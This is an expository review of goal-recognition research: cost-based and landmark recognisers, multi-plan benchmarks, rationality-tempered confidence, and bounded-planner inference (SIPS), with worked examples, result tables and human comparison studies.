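Ferguson and colleagues also give an exact formula for the gap. It depends on how far the players disagree and on how much their positions in the network overlap, so misjudging a less influential player can do more harm than misjudging the most influential one. In a ten-player example, player 4 loses 3.111 if it overestimates the outside influence on player 5, the most central player, but 3.783 if it makes the same mistake about the less central player 3. In random simulations the gap was sometimes negative, meaning that a player did better than it had predicted.

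The players in this analysis never learn from the outcome, but the two-player case shows what would happen if they tried. Player 1 expected to see 10 and saw 9.53. If it assumes that player 2 knows the game, it can explain the shortfall only by something about player 2 itself, and an outside influence of 0.91 on player 2, instead of the true 1, fits exactly. Player 1 would then be wrong about player 2's objective, even though player 2's only mistake was its assumption about player 1.

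## Goal recognisers tested on plans from a different planner

An agent usually has several equally good ways to reach its goal, and its planner determines which one the observer sees. Automated planning is the study of programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Most tests of goal recognition in this field have used only one plan per goal. A recogniser that does well on these tests may do worse when the agent takes another route or takes unnecessary steps.

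### Comparing the costs of plans

Older goal recognisers matched an agent's actions against a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with an ordinary planner. The observer has a list of candidate goals and a description of the world, including the starting state and the cost of every action. It sees some of the agent's actions, in order but possibly with gaps. For each goal, the planner finds the lowest cost of any plan that reaches it, and the lowest cost of any such plan that includes the observed actions. The goal stays on the list only if the two costs are equal.

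In one example, an agent restacks six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it take T off A, take R off E and pick up T. The shortest plan for each word has 14 moves, but only "tray" has a 14-move plan that includes those three, so the observer rules out the other two words.

This rule assumes an optimal agent, so one wasted move can eliminate every goal on the list. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned the costs into probabilities instead:

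Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ(G, O)))

Here c(G, O) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan for goal G that includes the observed actions O, and c(G, not O) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan for G that doesn't. The observer then applies Bayes' rule. The constant β is a rationality coefficient that applies to whole plans rather than single steps.

Their main example is a walk across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations, where a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. After six steps, reaching destination A costs about 11.2 by way of the observed path and about 8.1 without following it, so the difference, Δ, is 3.2. For destination C, Δ is only 0.8. With β = 1, the probability of the observed path is about 0.04 if the agent is heading for A and 0.30 if it is heading for C. If the two destinations were equally probable at the start, C is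 now about seven and a half times as probable as A. The agent's path is not a shortest path to any of the six destinations, so the 2009 rule would have eliminated them all, including the one the agent reaches.

However, the formula compares only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. Suppose a goal has four optimal plans and only one of them includes the observed actions. Then Δ is zero and the formula gives those actions a probability of 50%, although an agent that picked among the four at random would produce them 25% of the time. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and consider the approximation reasonable when better plans are much likelier than worse ones and each best plan is unique. The true probability also depends on how the agent's planner breaks ties, since a planner that always breaks them the same way might produce those actions every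 time or never.

The 2010 experiments contain an early test of planner mismatch, though Ramírez and Geffner did not present it as one. They ran the recogniser with a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, and again with a faster one that stops at the first plan it finds. In block-stacking problems with 20 candidate words, where the agent's own plans were optimal, the recogniser always had the true word among its top-ranked goals when it used the optimal planner. With the fast planner, it never did when given 10% of the actions, and did in only 73% of problems when given the whole plan. The gap was smaller in the other five domains, and absent in some. In two of those five, the agent's plans were suboptimal. With the optimal planner, the recogniser still had the true goal among its top-ranked goals at least 88% of the time, but there were only two or three candidate goals.

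### Landmarks

Running a planner twice for every candidate goal is slow. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) avoids this by using landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every plan for a goal. To put R on E, for example, the agent must at some point be holding R while nothing is on top of E. The recogniser works out each goal's landmarks once, checks which of them the observed actions reveal, and scores the goal by how complete its landmarks are. If the candidate words are RED, BED and SAD and the observer sees the agent take E off A and put it on D, the scores are 0.66, 0.54 and 0.58. A second version gives more weight to landmarks that few candidates share, which changes the scores to 0.58, 0.42 and 0.44.

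Since every plan for a goal passes through its landmarks, the method does not have to assume that the agent plans well. Pereira and colleagues proved that the true goal always gets the highest score, possibly tied with others, if the observer sees every action and no candidate goal is part of another. There is no such guarantee when the observer misses some actions, because the ones it sees may reveal no landmarks, or only landmarks that several goals share.

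### Five plans for every goal

For their 2009 benchmark, Ramírez and Geffner computed an optimal plan for each hidden goal and gave the recogniser either all of the plan's actions or a random 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them. Others have used the same design. *Partial-Order, Partially-Seen Observations of Fluents or Actions for Plan Recognition as Planning* (2019), for example, reuses the same problems and again computes one optimal plan for each.

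In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that all existing goal-recognition datasets are systematically biased because heuristic forward-search planners generated them. Such a planner works forward from the starting state and first explores the actions that look most promising by some estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. When a goal has many good plans, the estimate and the search order determine which one ends up in the benchmark. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017) had already pointed out that a recogniser can fail even on a perfectly rational agent observed without noise, if the recogniser's planner produces a different ideal plan from the agent's.

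Abdelwahed and colleagues reused the 2009 problems and generated five plans for each goal with SymK, a top-k planner, which finds the k best plans instead of just one. They randomly sampled actions from each plan and ran the landmark recogniser on all five samples. The Version Coverage Score is the share of the five that the recogniser gets right. They call the recogniser resilient on a goal if this share reaches a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 1.

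In their illustration, the candidate words are "raw", "draw", "row" and "ear", and the agent is spelling "draw". With half of the actions visible, the recogniser identified the word in only one of the five cases. This example is hard for any planner because the agent has to build the tower from the bottom, so the blocks read "raw" one move before it finishes "draw". Pereira and colleagues had warned that when one goal lies on the way to another, their method favours the nearer one until the agent has passed it.

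The main results use positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the goals returned by the recogniser that are correct. If it returns two goals and one is correct, its PPV is 50%. Each column gives the number of plans, out of five, on which the recogniser had to succeed.

| Actions seen | No requirement | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 57% | 45% | 31% | 22% | 13% |
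| 30% | 85% | 78% | 70% | 61% | 49% | 35% |
| 50% | 91% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The paper also reports accuracy, which falls much less, from 95% to 76% with a tenth of the actions seen and from 99% to 91% with half. Accuracy gives credit for every wrong goal that the recogniser rejects. With 20 candidates, a recogniser that names only one goal, and the wrong one, still scores 90%, so PPV is more informative here. The average number of goals named was 1.47 with a tenth of the actions seen and 1.11 with all of them.

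### How much of the drop comes from the choice of plan

The first column is a poor starting point for measuring the fall from 81% to 13%, because a recogniser that never found the right goal would also meet a requirement of zero successes. If the requirement starts at one success in five, PPV falls from 57% to 13% when the recogniser sees a tenth of the actions, and from 90% to 54% when it sees half. Some fall is also inevitable, because a recogniser that was right 80% of the time, independently on each plan, would be right on all five only 33% of the time.

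The landmark recogniser does worse on the new dataset than on the old one only under strict consistency requirements, which nobody applied to the old dataset. Its accuracy on the old dataset was 85% with a tenth of the actions seen and 95% with half. On the new dataset, it is 95% and 99% with no consistency requirement, and 86% and 98% when the recogniser has to succeed on two plans of five. Abdelwahed and colleagues take the comparison as evidence of planner bias, but the recogniser does not learn from examples, so it can't have been fitted to the kinds of plans the old benchmark's planners produce. If the old benchmark is biased, the bias is in which methods it makes look reliable.

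The test also varies both the plan and the random sample of actions the observer sees, so it can't separate their effects. In the 2009 block-stacking problems, the average plan had fewer than nine moves, so an observer who saw 10% of them saw about one. By Ramírez and Geffner's count, that one move was compatible with an optimal plan for about 10 of the 20 candidate words. Because of this ambiguity, five different random moves from the same plan would also have led to inconsistent answers, even without a planner mismatch. A control that varies only the sample would be easy to run, because the 2009 benchmark already contains three random samples from each plan at every observation level below 100%.

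A different scoring rule would help too. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) counts a goal as correct if some plan for it fits the observations and is no more wasteful than the agent's actual plan. This rule doesn't penalise a recogniser for naming several goals when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

In the bottom row of the table, the recogniser sees every action, so the five cases differ only in the plan. PPV barely changes across them, from 95% to 93%. Pereira and colleagues' theorem all but guarantees this for a landmark recogniser, and the result does not show whether the choice of plan matters for a recogniser that compares costs.

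The study also tested only one recogniser, on plans from a single planner. Because SymK looks for optimal plans, no agent in the test wanders, gives up its search early or overlooks an action. The results therefore show how sensitive the recogniser is to which good plan the agent chooses, and much less about what happens when the agent plans differently. Abdelwahed and colleagues propose using a variety of planners next. Their case for testing several plans per goal still holds, because results averaged over one plan per goal cannot show whether a recogniser identifies a goal when the agent takes one route but misses it when the agent takes another.

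*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) found a much clearer effect. It gives the example of someone who could walk to the grocery by going east and then north or north and then east. Both routes take the same time, but this person always goes north first because there is a park on the way. If they set off east, they are probably going to work, but an observer who only knows which routes are shortest will consider the grocery just as likely. Elhadad and colleagues simulated agents with such fixed preferences on a small grid. A recogniser that had learned optimal behaviour for each goal by trial and error did little better than chance.

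One remedy is to count plans instead of looking only at the cheapest. Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, have the observer sample possible courses of action and give each a weight for how likely the agent is to prefer it. The probability of the observed actions given a goal is then

P(O | G) = (total weight of sampled plans for G that begin with O) / (total weight of all sampled plans for G)

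If one of four equally weighted plans begins with the observed actions, this gives 25%, whereas the cost-difference formula gave 50%. The weights make the assumed planner explicit. An observer who thinks the agent is rational gives short plans more weight, and one who thinks it has a favourite route can give that route more. But Rosa and colleagues used the idea to guide a planner's own search and did not test it on recognising other agents' goals.

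### Losing confidence when the agent looks irrational

Agents that waste effort cause a different problem. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) begin by asking how an observer could notice waste without knowing the goal. Someone who peels potatoes is wasting effort if they want fried eggs but not if they want boiled potatoes. But if the only candidate goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, heating the oven is a waste whichever they want. Masters and Sardina call one sequence of actions strictly less rational than another if it raises the cost of reaching every candidate goal.

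Masters and Sardina proved that if the waste adds the same cost for every goal, Ramírez and Geffner's formula raises the probability of the leading goal, although one would expect such behaviour to make an observer less sure. Suppose there are two goals, each with an optimal cost of 10, and the observed actions give cost differences of Δ = 0 for the first and Δ = 2 for the second. With β = 1 and equal priors, the first goal has a probability of 81%. If the agent wastes five steps, the differences become 5 and 7, and the probability rises to 88%.

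The cause is the 1 in the denominator of the formula. While Δ is small, the 1 lowers the leading goal's score more than the others. As the waste grows, the 1 becomes negligible and the ratio of the two scores approaches e², or about 7.4. Adding the same misfit to every hypothesis therefore increases the observer's confidence here, whereas in the general law about misspecified models it leaves confidence unchanged.

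Masters and Sardina's correction begins with a rationality measure:

RM = the largest value, over all candidate goals G, of c(G) / c(G, O)

where c(G) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G from the start, whether or not it includes the observed actions. The measure is 1 if the observed actions lie on an optimal plan for at least one goal, and it falls towards 0 as the agent does things that help with none of them. The observer then uses it to set the rationality coefficient:

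P(G | O) ∝ exp(−β × Δ(G, O)), with β = RM^γ

The constant γ sets how quickly confidence drops, and Masters and Sardina use γ = 2 in their examples. In the two-goal example, the first goal has a probability of 88% before the agent wastes any steps. After five wasted steps, RM is 10/15, β is 0.44, and the probability falls to 71%. After 20, it falls to 56%.

The ratio in RM comes from a rival formula by Mor Vered and colleagues, which uses it directly as each goal's score. As waste accumulates, that formula comes to favour whichever goal costs the most to reach, regardless of where the agent is.

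Masters and Sardina compared the formulas on a grid with three goals. In one case, the agent walks straight towards the first goal until it reaches a certain cell, then repeatedly walks a loop that returns to that cell. The table shows the probability of the first goal each time the agent is in that cell.

| Visit to the cell | Ramírez and Geffner, β = 0.1 | Masters and Sardina |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 98% |
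| Second | 47% | 58% |
| Third | 48% | 43% |
| Tenth | 48% | 34% |

By the tenth visit, their observer's estimate is almost back to one in three, the probability it would assign with no evidence. In a second case, the agent zigzags between goals. With β = 1, the original formula gives the third goal a probability of 98% at one point and the first goal more than 99% a little later. The tempered formula gives 63% and 60% at the same two points. By the end of the path, the tempered formula puts the most and least probable goals 7 percentage points apart, compared with 58 for the original.

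The correction changes only the observer's confidence. Masters and Sardina proved that their formula always ranks the goals in the same order as the original, so an observer that ranks the wrong goal first will continue to do so. RM also stays high when a mismatched agent happens to look efficient. The short-sighted agent at the fork looks like an efficient agent that wants the prize on the left, and an agent that deliberately takes the shortest path to a decoy would score 1 until it turned away. SymK's five plans were all efficient, so RM would have stayed at or near 1 on all of them, and the correction would have done little for an observer misled by an unfamiliar but efficient plan.

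The measure also covers everything the agent has done so far, so confidence returns slowly if an erratic agent settles down. Masters and Sardina left that problem for later work. Another objection is that inefficient behaviour can be informative. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments in which people often recognised the goal of a far-from-optimal movement quickly and correctly, but took longer over optimal movements. An observer who always treats inefficiency as a reason for doubt would miss whatever information those people were using.

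The evidence for the formula is proofs and worked examples on a grid, with no test on a benchmark or on real agents. The 2021 journal version, *Expecting the unexpected*, keeps the measure and also shows that, in path planning, an observer who knows only the agent's start and current positions can compute the same probabilities as one who uses the whole path. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* uses a similar score as part of its method. Nobody seems to have tested Masters and Sardina's own measure in 2025 or 2026. The measure never changes the ranking of goals, so a benchmark that only checks which goal comes first could not show any benefit. A test would have to check whether an observer that reports 60% confidence is right about 60% of the time.

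### Learning how the agent reaches each goal

Elhadad and colleagues cite Masters and Sardina but take another approach, which can change the ranking. Their recogniser, GRAIL, drops the assumption of near-optimal behaviour and learns from recordings how the agent acts when it pursues each candidate goal. It then picks the goal whose learned behaviour best matches the new observations. (Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the bounded-planner method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, instead models how the agent searches for a plan, and language models can serve as recognisers without any explicit planner.)

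GRAIL was almost always right about the agents with a favourite route. Elhadad and colleagues also tested it on agents that made pointless turns before every move. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of named goals that are right with the share of true goals that are found, and has a maximum of 1. With six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84, against 0.57 for the older recogniser that had learned optimal behaviour. With two goals and 10% visible, the older recogniser scored slightly higher, 0.83 to 0.80. Each figure is an average over only ten tasks, and scores varied widely between tasks. The longer version of *GRAIL* concludes that the older methods do better only when the recorded behaviour is perfect or there are very few goals.

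GRAIL needs recordings of the agent pursuing every goal on the list, seven per goal in the grid experiments and 150 per goal for a simulated robot arm. The test paths came from the same kind of agent as the training paths, with the same habits or kind of noise. The experiments therefore show that an observer can learn one unusual planner from examples, but not what happens when the next agent has different habits, such as a neighbour who walks to the same grocery but avoids the park.

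## Agents that plan only part of the way and have to backtrack

Most observers have no recordings like those GRAIL learns from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead used their bounded planner, which acts on partial plans, as the observer's general model of the agent. An agent that plans this way might walk past a key, find out at a locked door that it needs the key, and go back for it. Their 2020 paper is the fullest early test of an inference method on agents whose planners differ from the one built into the method.

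Most of the examples come from a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so an agent that opens the wrong door may never be able to reach its gem. The observer sees the whole maze and has to infer which gem the agent wants.

### How the agent plans

The agent's search budget η is a random limit on the number of states it examines. A state consists of the agent's position, the keys it holds and the doors that are still locked.

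η ~ NegativeBinomial(r, q), with mean r × q / (1 − q)

Two settings, q and r, determine how persistent the agent is. After each state, it continues with probability q, and it gives up once it has failed to continue r times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 states. With r = 2 and q = 0.8, the average is 8.

The agent searches with a noisy version of A*. Standard A* always looks next at the state with the lowest f, which is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Noise sometimes makes the agent look at a worse state instead. The estimate is called the heuristic, and in the maze it is the Manhattan distance, the number of squares across plus the number up or down, ignoring walls and doors.

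When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last state it examined. It replans, with a new budget, only when that path ends or something unexpected happens.

The heuristic keeps this agent moving towards a distant gem even when it plans only a few steps ahead, whereas the short-sighted agent at the fork gave no value to anything beyond its horizon. This agent's mistakes come from what the heuristic leaves out. It rates a square next to the gem highly even if a locked door stands between them, so the agent tends to walk towards the gem first and discover later that it needs a key.

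### How the observer keeps up

No observer could sum over every plan the agent might have made, so Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) keeps a sample of guesses, called particles. Each particle pairs a goal with a partial plan. The accuracy tests used 10 particles per goal.

After each move, SIPS compares the observed state with the state each guess predicted, and multiplies the guess's weight by the probability of that observation under the guess. When a guess's plan runs out, SIPS extends it by running the assumed planner from that point. The probability that a gem is the agent's goal is the total weight of the guesses in which that gem is the goal, divided by the total weight of all guesses.

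SIPS allows for a little noise in what it observes, so a wrong prediction lowers a guess's weight without eliminating it. With the paper's settings, a guess that puts the agent one square from its real position loses weight by a factor of about 3,000 relative to a correct one. From time to time, SIPS drops the guesses with the lowest weights and copies those with the highest. An optional step called rejuvenation proposes new goals close to the agent's current position and reworks plans from the point where they went wrong, so a discarded goal can come back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used rejuvenation in their worked examples but left it out of the accuracy tests because it is slow and hard to tune.

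### Going back for the second key

In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. It picks up one key, walks past another, unlocks the first door and then turns back for the key it passed. Until it turns back, its path fits the yellow gem better, and both SIPS and human observers favour yellow. Both switch to blue once the agent turns back, but a Boltzmann observer keeps giving yellow a high probability.

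Under the Boltzmann model, a walk back can be a run of separate errors. How unlikely each error looks depends on the distance to the gem. Suppose a gem is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and β is 5, as in the paper's comparison. For an agent n steps from the gem,

P(step towards) / P(step away) = exp(5 × (0.9^(n−1) − 0.9^(n+1)))

At 5 steps this ratio is about 1.9, and at 20 steps it is only 1.14, so each backward step is fairly weak evidence against the yellow hypothesis. In the SIPS model, the agent makes no accidental steps. It turns back only when a new plan leads that way, and a search for the yellow gem would seldom produce a plan that leads to the second key.

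Discounting also caused a stranger error. Early in the same example, the agent moved right, which made sense for all three gems. The Boltzmann observer favoured the red gem only because, in its model, agents move more purposefully towards nearby goals.

The gap is wider when the agent fails. In another example, the agent ignores two keys it will need and uses its only key on the first of the blue gem's doors, so it can no longer reach any gem. SIPS had already inferred that blue was the goal, and its inference did not change. The Boltzmann observer rated red most likely and then stopped updating, since no path led to any goal. A recogniser adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison returned to a probability of one-third for each gem, because its formula assumes that the agent can still reach its goal. In a similar failure where the agent could still reach the yellow gem, that recogniser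 identified yellow as the goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the observers' probabilities with those of eight people (five, according to the supplement) on ten trajectories, six of which included poor or failed plans. The correlation was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer. Both observers had some help. The maze has about 100,000 states, and the Boltzmann observer could compute useful values only with advance access to the test trajectories. In at least one of the failure examples, SIPS assumed a different heuristic, the distance through the maze ignoring doors. The comparison is also small, and it measures agreement with people's guesses, which can be wrong.

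### Agents with other planners

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, worried that the method's success depended on the observer having the agent's own planning algorithm. The mismatch tests address this by keeping the SIPS observer's assumptions fixed and changing the agents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also used a second puzzle, Block Words, in which the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The table gives the share of trajectories on which SIPS ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of the path. Guessing would be right 33% of the time in the maze and 20% in Block Words.

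| How the agent planned | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| As SIPS assumed | 73% | 87% |
| Less persistent (q = 0.9) | 60% | 83% |
| Much less persistent (q = 0.8) | 53% | 70% |
| Noisier search | 67% | 83% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 58% | 82% |
| Optimal | 80% | 80% |
| A different heuristic | 80% or 90% | 43% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

Most of these mismatches did limited harm to goal inference. SIPS did better on optimal agents in the maze than on the agents it was built for, presumably because a direct route is stronger evidence of the goal than a wandering one. The results for people are encouraging, since nobody knows what planner they used. Each person solved 15 problems of each kind, which gives 75 trajectories per puzzle. However, according to the supplement, the program recorded a person's actions once they achieved the goal, so the test may contain none of the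 irreversible failures for which SIPS has the biggest advantage. The paper also gives no result for a Boltzmann observer on the same human trajectories, so we cannot tell whether the bounded planner was a better assumption about those people than the Boltzmann model.

### Separating a wrong model from noisy behaviour

A low score in this table can have two causes. The observer may have the wrong planner model, or the agent may behave so erratically that even the right model would not help. To tell them apart, one has to show the same agents to an observer that assumes their true planner. The paper's supplementary tables do this for several settings:

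| Puzzle and true planner | Right assumption | Wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, q = 0.8 | 73% | 53% (assumes 0.95) |
| Maze, r = 1 | 80% | 60% (assumes 2) |
| Maze, maze-distance heuristic | 90% | 80% (assumes Manhattan distance) |
| Blocks, q = 0.8 | 80% | 70% (assumes 0.95) |
| Blocks, goal-count heuristic | 37% | 43% (assumes additive) |
| Blocks, additive heuristic | 77% | 33% (assumes goal-count) |

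The last two rows show the confound most clearly. The goal-count heuristic counts the goal conditions that remain unmet, such as one block resting on another. It gives no credit for clearing a block out of the way, so the agent's behaviour is close to random. Even an observer that knows the agent's heuristic scores only 37%, so the 43% in the first table reflects how hard these agents' goals are to infer under either assumption, rather than severe damage from a mismatch.

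The additive heuristic is more informative. It estimates the work needed for each condition separately, ignoring that one move can undo another, and adds up the estimates. An observer that knows an agent uses this heuristic scores 77%, while one that assumes goal-count scores 33% on the same kind of agent, so the mismatch alone lowers the score by 44 points. Assuming that an agent is more erratic than it is can therefore make inference much worse, even though the assumption seems cautious.

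In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' maze experiments, the whole 20-point drop in accuracy for impatient agents with q = 0.8 seems to come from the mismatch between agent and observer. They attribute the drop partly to highly random behaviour, but in their supplementary tables an observer that assumed q = 0.8 scored 73%, as high as SIPS scored with the default agents. They also cite a 90% score for agents that use the maze-distance heuristic as evidence that accuracy can improve when mismatched agents plan better than assumed, but in the supplement the observer that assumed maze distance got that score. The mismatched observer scored 80%, slightly below the 83% in the same sub-table for an agent and observer that both used Manhattan distance.

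The supplementary scores are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 trajectories per cell, so a difference of 20 points would be six trajectories. The default pairing of agent and observer appears in four sub-tables for each puzzle. It scores 73%, 73%, 73% and 83% in the maze, and 77%, 80%, 87% and 87% with the blocks, a range of 10 points in each. A difference of 10 points may therefore be luck, but one of 44 points is very unlikely to be.

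For Block Words, the average across the sub-tables for r, q and the search noise is 84% when the observer assumes the right value and 83% when it assumes a wrong one. The heuristic matters far more because a wrong one changes which states look attractive, whereas a wrong budget or noise level changes how far the observer expects the agent to plan and how often it expects the agent to stray.

The approximation in SIPS is a further source of error. The third test world, Taxi, is small enough for a program to compute the Boltzmann observer's values properly. On agents that planned just as SIPS assumed, the Boltzmann observer named the right goal 92% of the time after three-quarters of the path, even though it had the wrong model of their planning. SIPS did so only 67% of the time. On average, no observer can name the right goal more often than an exact Bayesian with the right planner model and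 the right prior, so most of the shortfall in SIPS must come from how it computes its answer, with ten guesses per goal and a heavy penalty for each wrong square.

These tests count only how often the mismatched observer ranked the true goal first, so a narrow miss and a confident error score the same. Deciding when a robot should ask before helping would also require the probabilities the observer assigned to each goal.

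Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Research Statement*, reports that a later, improved version of SIPS matches the accuracy of exact Bayesian inference with as many as 800 possible goals and takes as little as 0.08 seconds per action. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) explains how this version works without a short list of goals. It proposes words based on how the blocks are arranged, then tests each word against the agent's plan. If someone puts I on top of N and K, it might propose "pink". If they then put T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to take T off again. This test still depends on the assumed planner, since an agent that doesn't look ahead might cover the P and still want "pink".

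### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

SIPS originally modeled only one kind of mistake, a plan that stops too early. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) added two more. An agent can temporarily confuse its goal, such as spelling "cwoer" when it wants "cower", or it can slip and take an action it did not plan. The length of the error helps an observer tell a slip from a bad plan. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the house has probably slipped, while someone who gets as far as the bus stop probably forgot to plan for the keys.

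The researchers asked people to infer goals from 16 trajectories in the maze and 16 with the blocks, and analysed answers from 18 people for the maze and 27 for the blocks. They compared these answers with the inferences of the full model, of versions that lacked one kind of mistake, and of a Boltzmann observer. The correlation between people's answers and the full model's inferences was 0.88 in the maze and 0.89 with the blocks.

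How much worse the model did without a given part depended on the puzzle. In the maze, the version without limits on planning and the Boltzmann observer both did much worse on trajectories with mistaken plans. One agent wanted the red gem but used up a key on its first door and could no longer get through the second. As soon as the first door opened, people recognised the goal, but the Boltzmann observer lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. When the agent's only errors were slips, the observers that allowed only for slips fitted people's answers slightly better than the full model.

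With the blocks, the version without slips did worst on every kind of trajectory. The full model did best when the agent misspelled its word. People identified "cower" once the agent had stacked all five letters, even in the wrong order, while the Boltzmann observer gave "cower" and "power" equal weight until the agent finished correcting the mistake. But the Boltzmann observer matched people's judgments well on short-sighted plans in this puzzle. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this is because the agents only had to undo one or two moves, which action noise can explain. Roughly, then, the Boltzmann observer is good enough for brief corrections, but fails when an agent has to retrace a long path or can no longer reach its goal.

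The correlations somewhat overstate how well all the models predict people's answers, because the researchers fitted each model's settings separately to every trajectory. They justify this by arguing that people adjust their view of each individual they watch. That may be true, but the models were never tested on trajectories they had not already been fitted to. The full model has a further advantage over the reduced ones because it has more settings to adjust.

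### What planner do people assume?

In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) tested the same idea with more people and without fitting the planner to each case. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box through a maze. Their 95 participants first tried to solve puzzles themselves, some of which were impossible. On the impossible ones, they took an average of about 15 steps before giving up, so most of them evidently acted before they had a complete plan.

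The participants then watched a player make a few moves and judged which of two places the box was meant for. Zhang and colleagues compared their answers with those of model observers that assumed different planners. A model that assumed an online planner, which looks some way ahead and then moves, matched the participants' answers far better than one based on Ramírez and Geffner's comparison of complete plans. It did about as well as, or better than, models built from the participants' own moves. People apparently expect others to plan as they go, much as they do themselves.

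Part of the gap comes from the choice of puzzles. In two of the three groups of maps, the researchers deliberately made the moves uninformative to an observer that compares complete plans, so it could only answer 50–50. The more informative result comes from the third group, where people's average confidence in the reachable place fell from 56% to 24% when the player moved towards a place that the box could never reach. People readily inferred that the player was attempting something impossible, which an observer that considers only successful plans would rule out.

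The study also looked at pauses, which are direct evidence about planning. When one destination was easy, people were 86% confident in it if the player moved quickly at the key step and 75% if the player stopped to think first. Adding pauses to the observer's model improved the fit on maps with an easy destination but worsened it on the others, with no improvement overall.

### Newer tests on people and robots

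No later study seems to have repeated the test of swapping the true and assumed heuristics on a larger scale. Zhi-Xuan, in *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), describes SIPS as robust to people's planning mistakes. Other recent work tests related assumptions in other settings, and *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* infers the search budget along with the goal.

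The simple noisy model does well on tasks that require little planning. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) uses an observer that expects people to move a cursor roughly straight towards their target, with errors. The researchers calibrated it on 1,968 cursor movements and tested it on 194 others. It identified the target 75% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91% after half and 99% after three-quarters. This task has no keys to collect and no way to get locked out, so the agent has few chances to make the mistakes that misled the Boltzmann observer in the maze.

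Inferring goals is harder for a robot that learns household tasks by watching people. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* uses a vision-language model to propose what a demonstrator is trying to do and a planner to score how sensible the demonstration would be under each proposal. The scoring allows for inefficient plans and clumsy movements. Compared with robots that planned from a vision-language model without this scoring, it raised success on new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. But it assigns zero probability to any goal that the demonstration does not achieve. If a person tries to stand a spatula in a pot and drops it on the floor, "put the spatula in the pot" is ruled out. SIPS can still infer such a goal, because its model allows an agent to carry out a sensible partial plan that ends in failure.

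*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), the most recent test, assumes that people look a limited distance ahead and that this distance changes with the situation. Its method learns one reward function and a separate way of acting for each depth of planning, then mixes these ways of acting according to the state. On two simulated road tasks, it imitated human drivers more closely than a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The inferred depth also correlated with independent psychological measures of the drivers. On the highway task, however, the inferred shifts in depth were only weakly reproducible across training runs with different random starting points, with values of 0.17 to 0.28. A method can therefore imitate drivers without giving a stable account of how far ahead they were looking.

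## People who look only a few steps ahead or overlook options

The agents in the mazes revealed their mistakes when they had to turn back, but people's everyday failings often leave no such sign. Suppose someone smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes that people choose what they value will predict this person's behavior well but conclude that they value smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to argue that an observer should allow for specific failings, such as false beliefs and giving in to temptation, instead of treating every departure from the best choice as random error.

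### A walk past the donut store

An agent that discounts by a constant factor per step never changes its mind merely because time passes. Under hyperbolic discounting it can. A reward that comes after a delay d then counts for only a fraction of its value:

1 / (1 + k × d)

The constant k sets how steeply a person discounts delayed rewards. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. From a month away the preference reverses, because $110 after 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 after 30 days counts as $3.23. A person who discounts like this plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 on the thirtieth day.

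When a person's ranking of options changes over time, how they act over several steps depends on whether they foresee the change. A naive planner assumes that their future self will rank the options as they do now, while a sophisticated planner predicts the change and plans around it. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and Beth, who are looking for a place to eat and both get more from the vegetarian café than from the donut store. The shortest route to the café passes one branch of the donut store, and another branch is slightly closer to where they start. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route but goes into the donut store when she reaches it. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the store.

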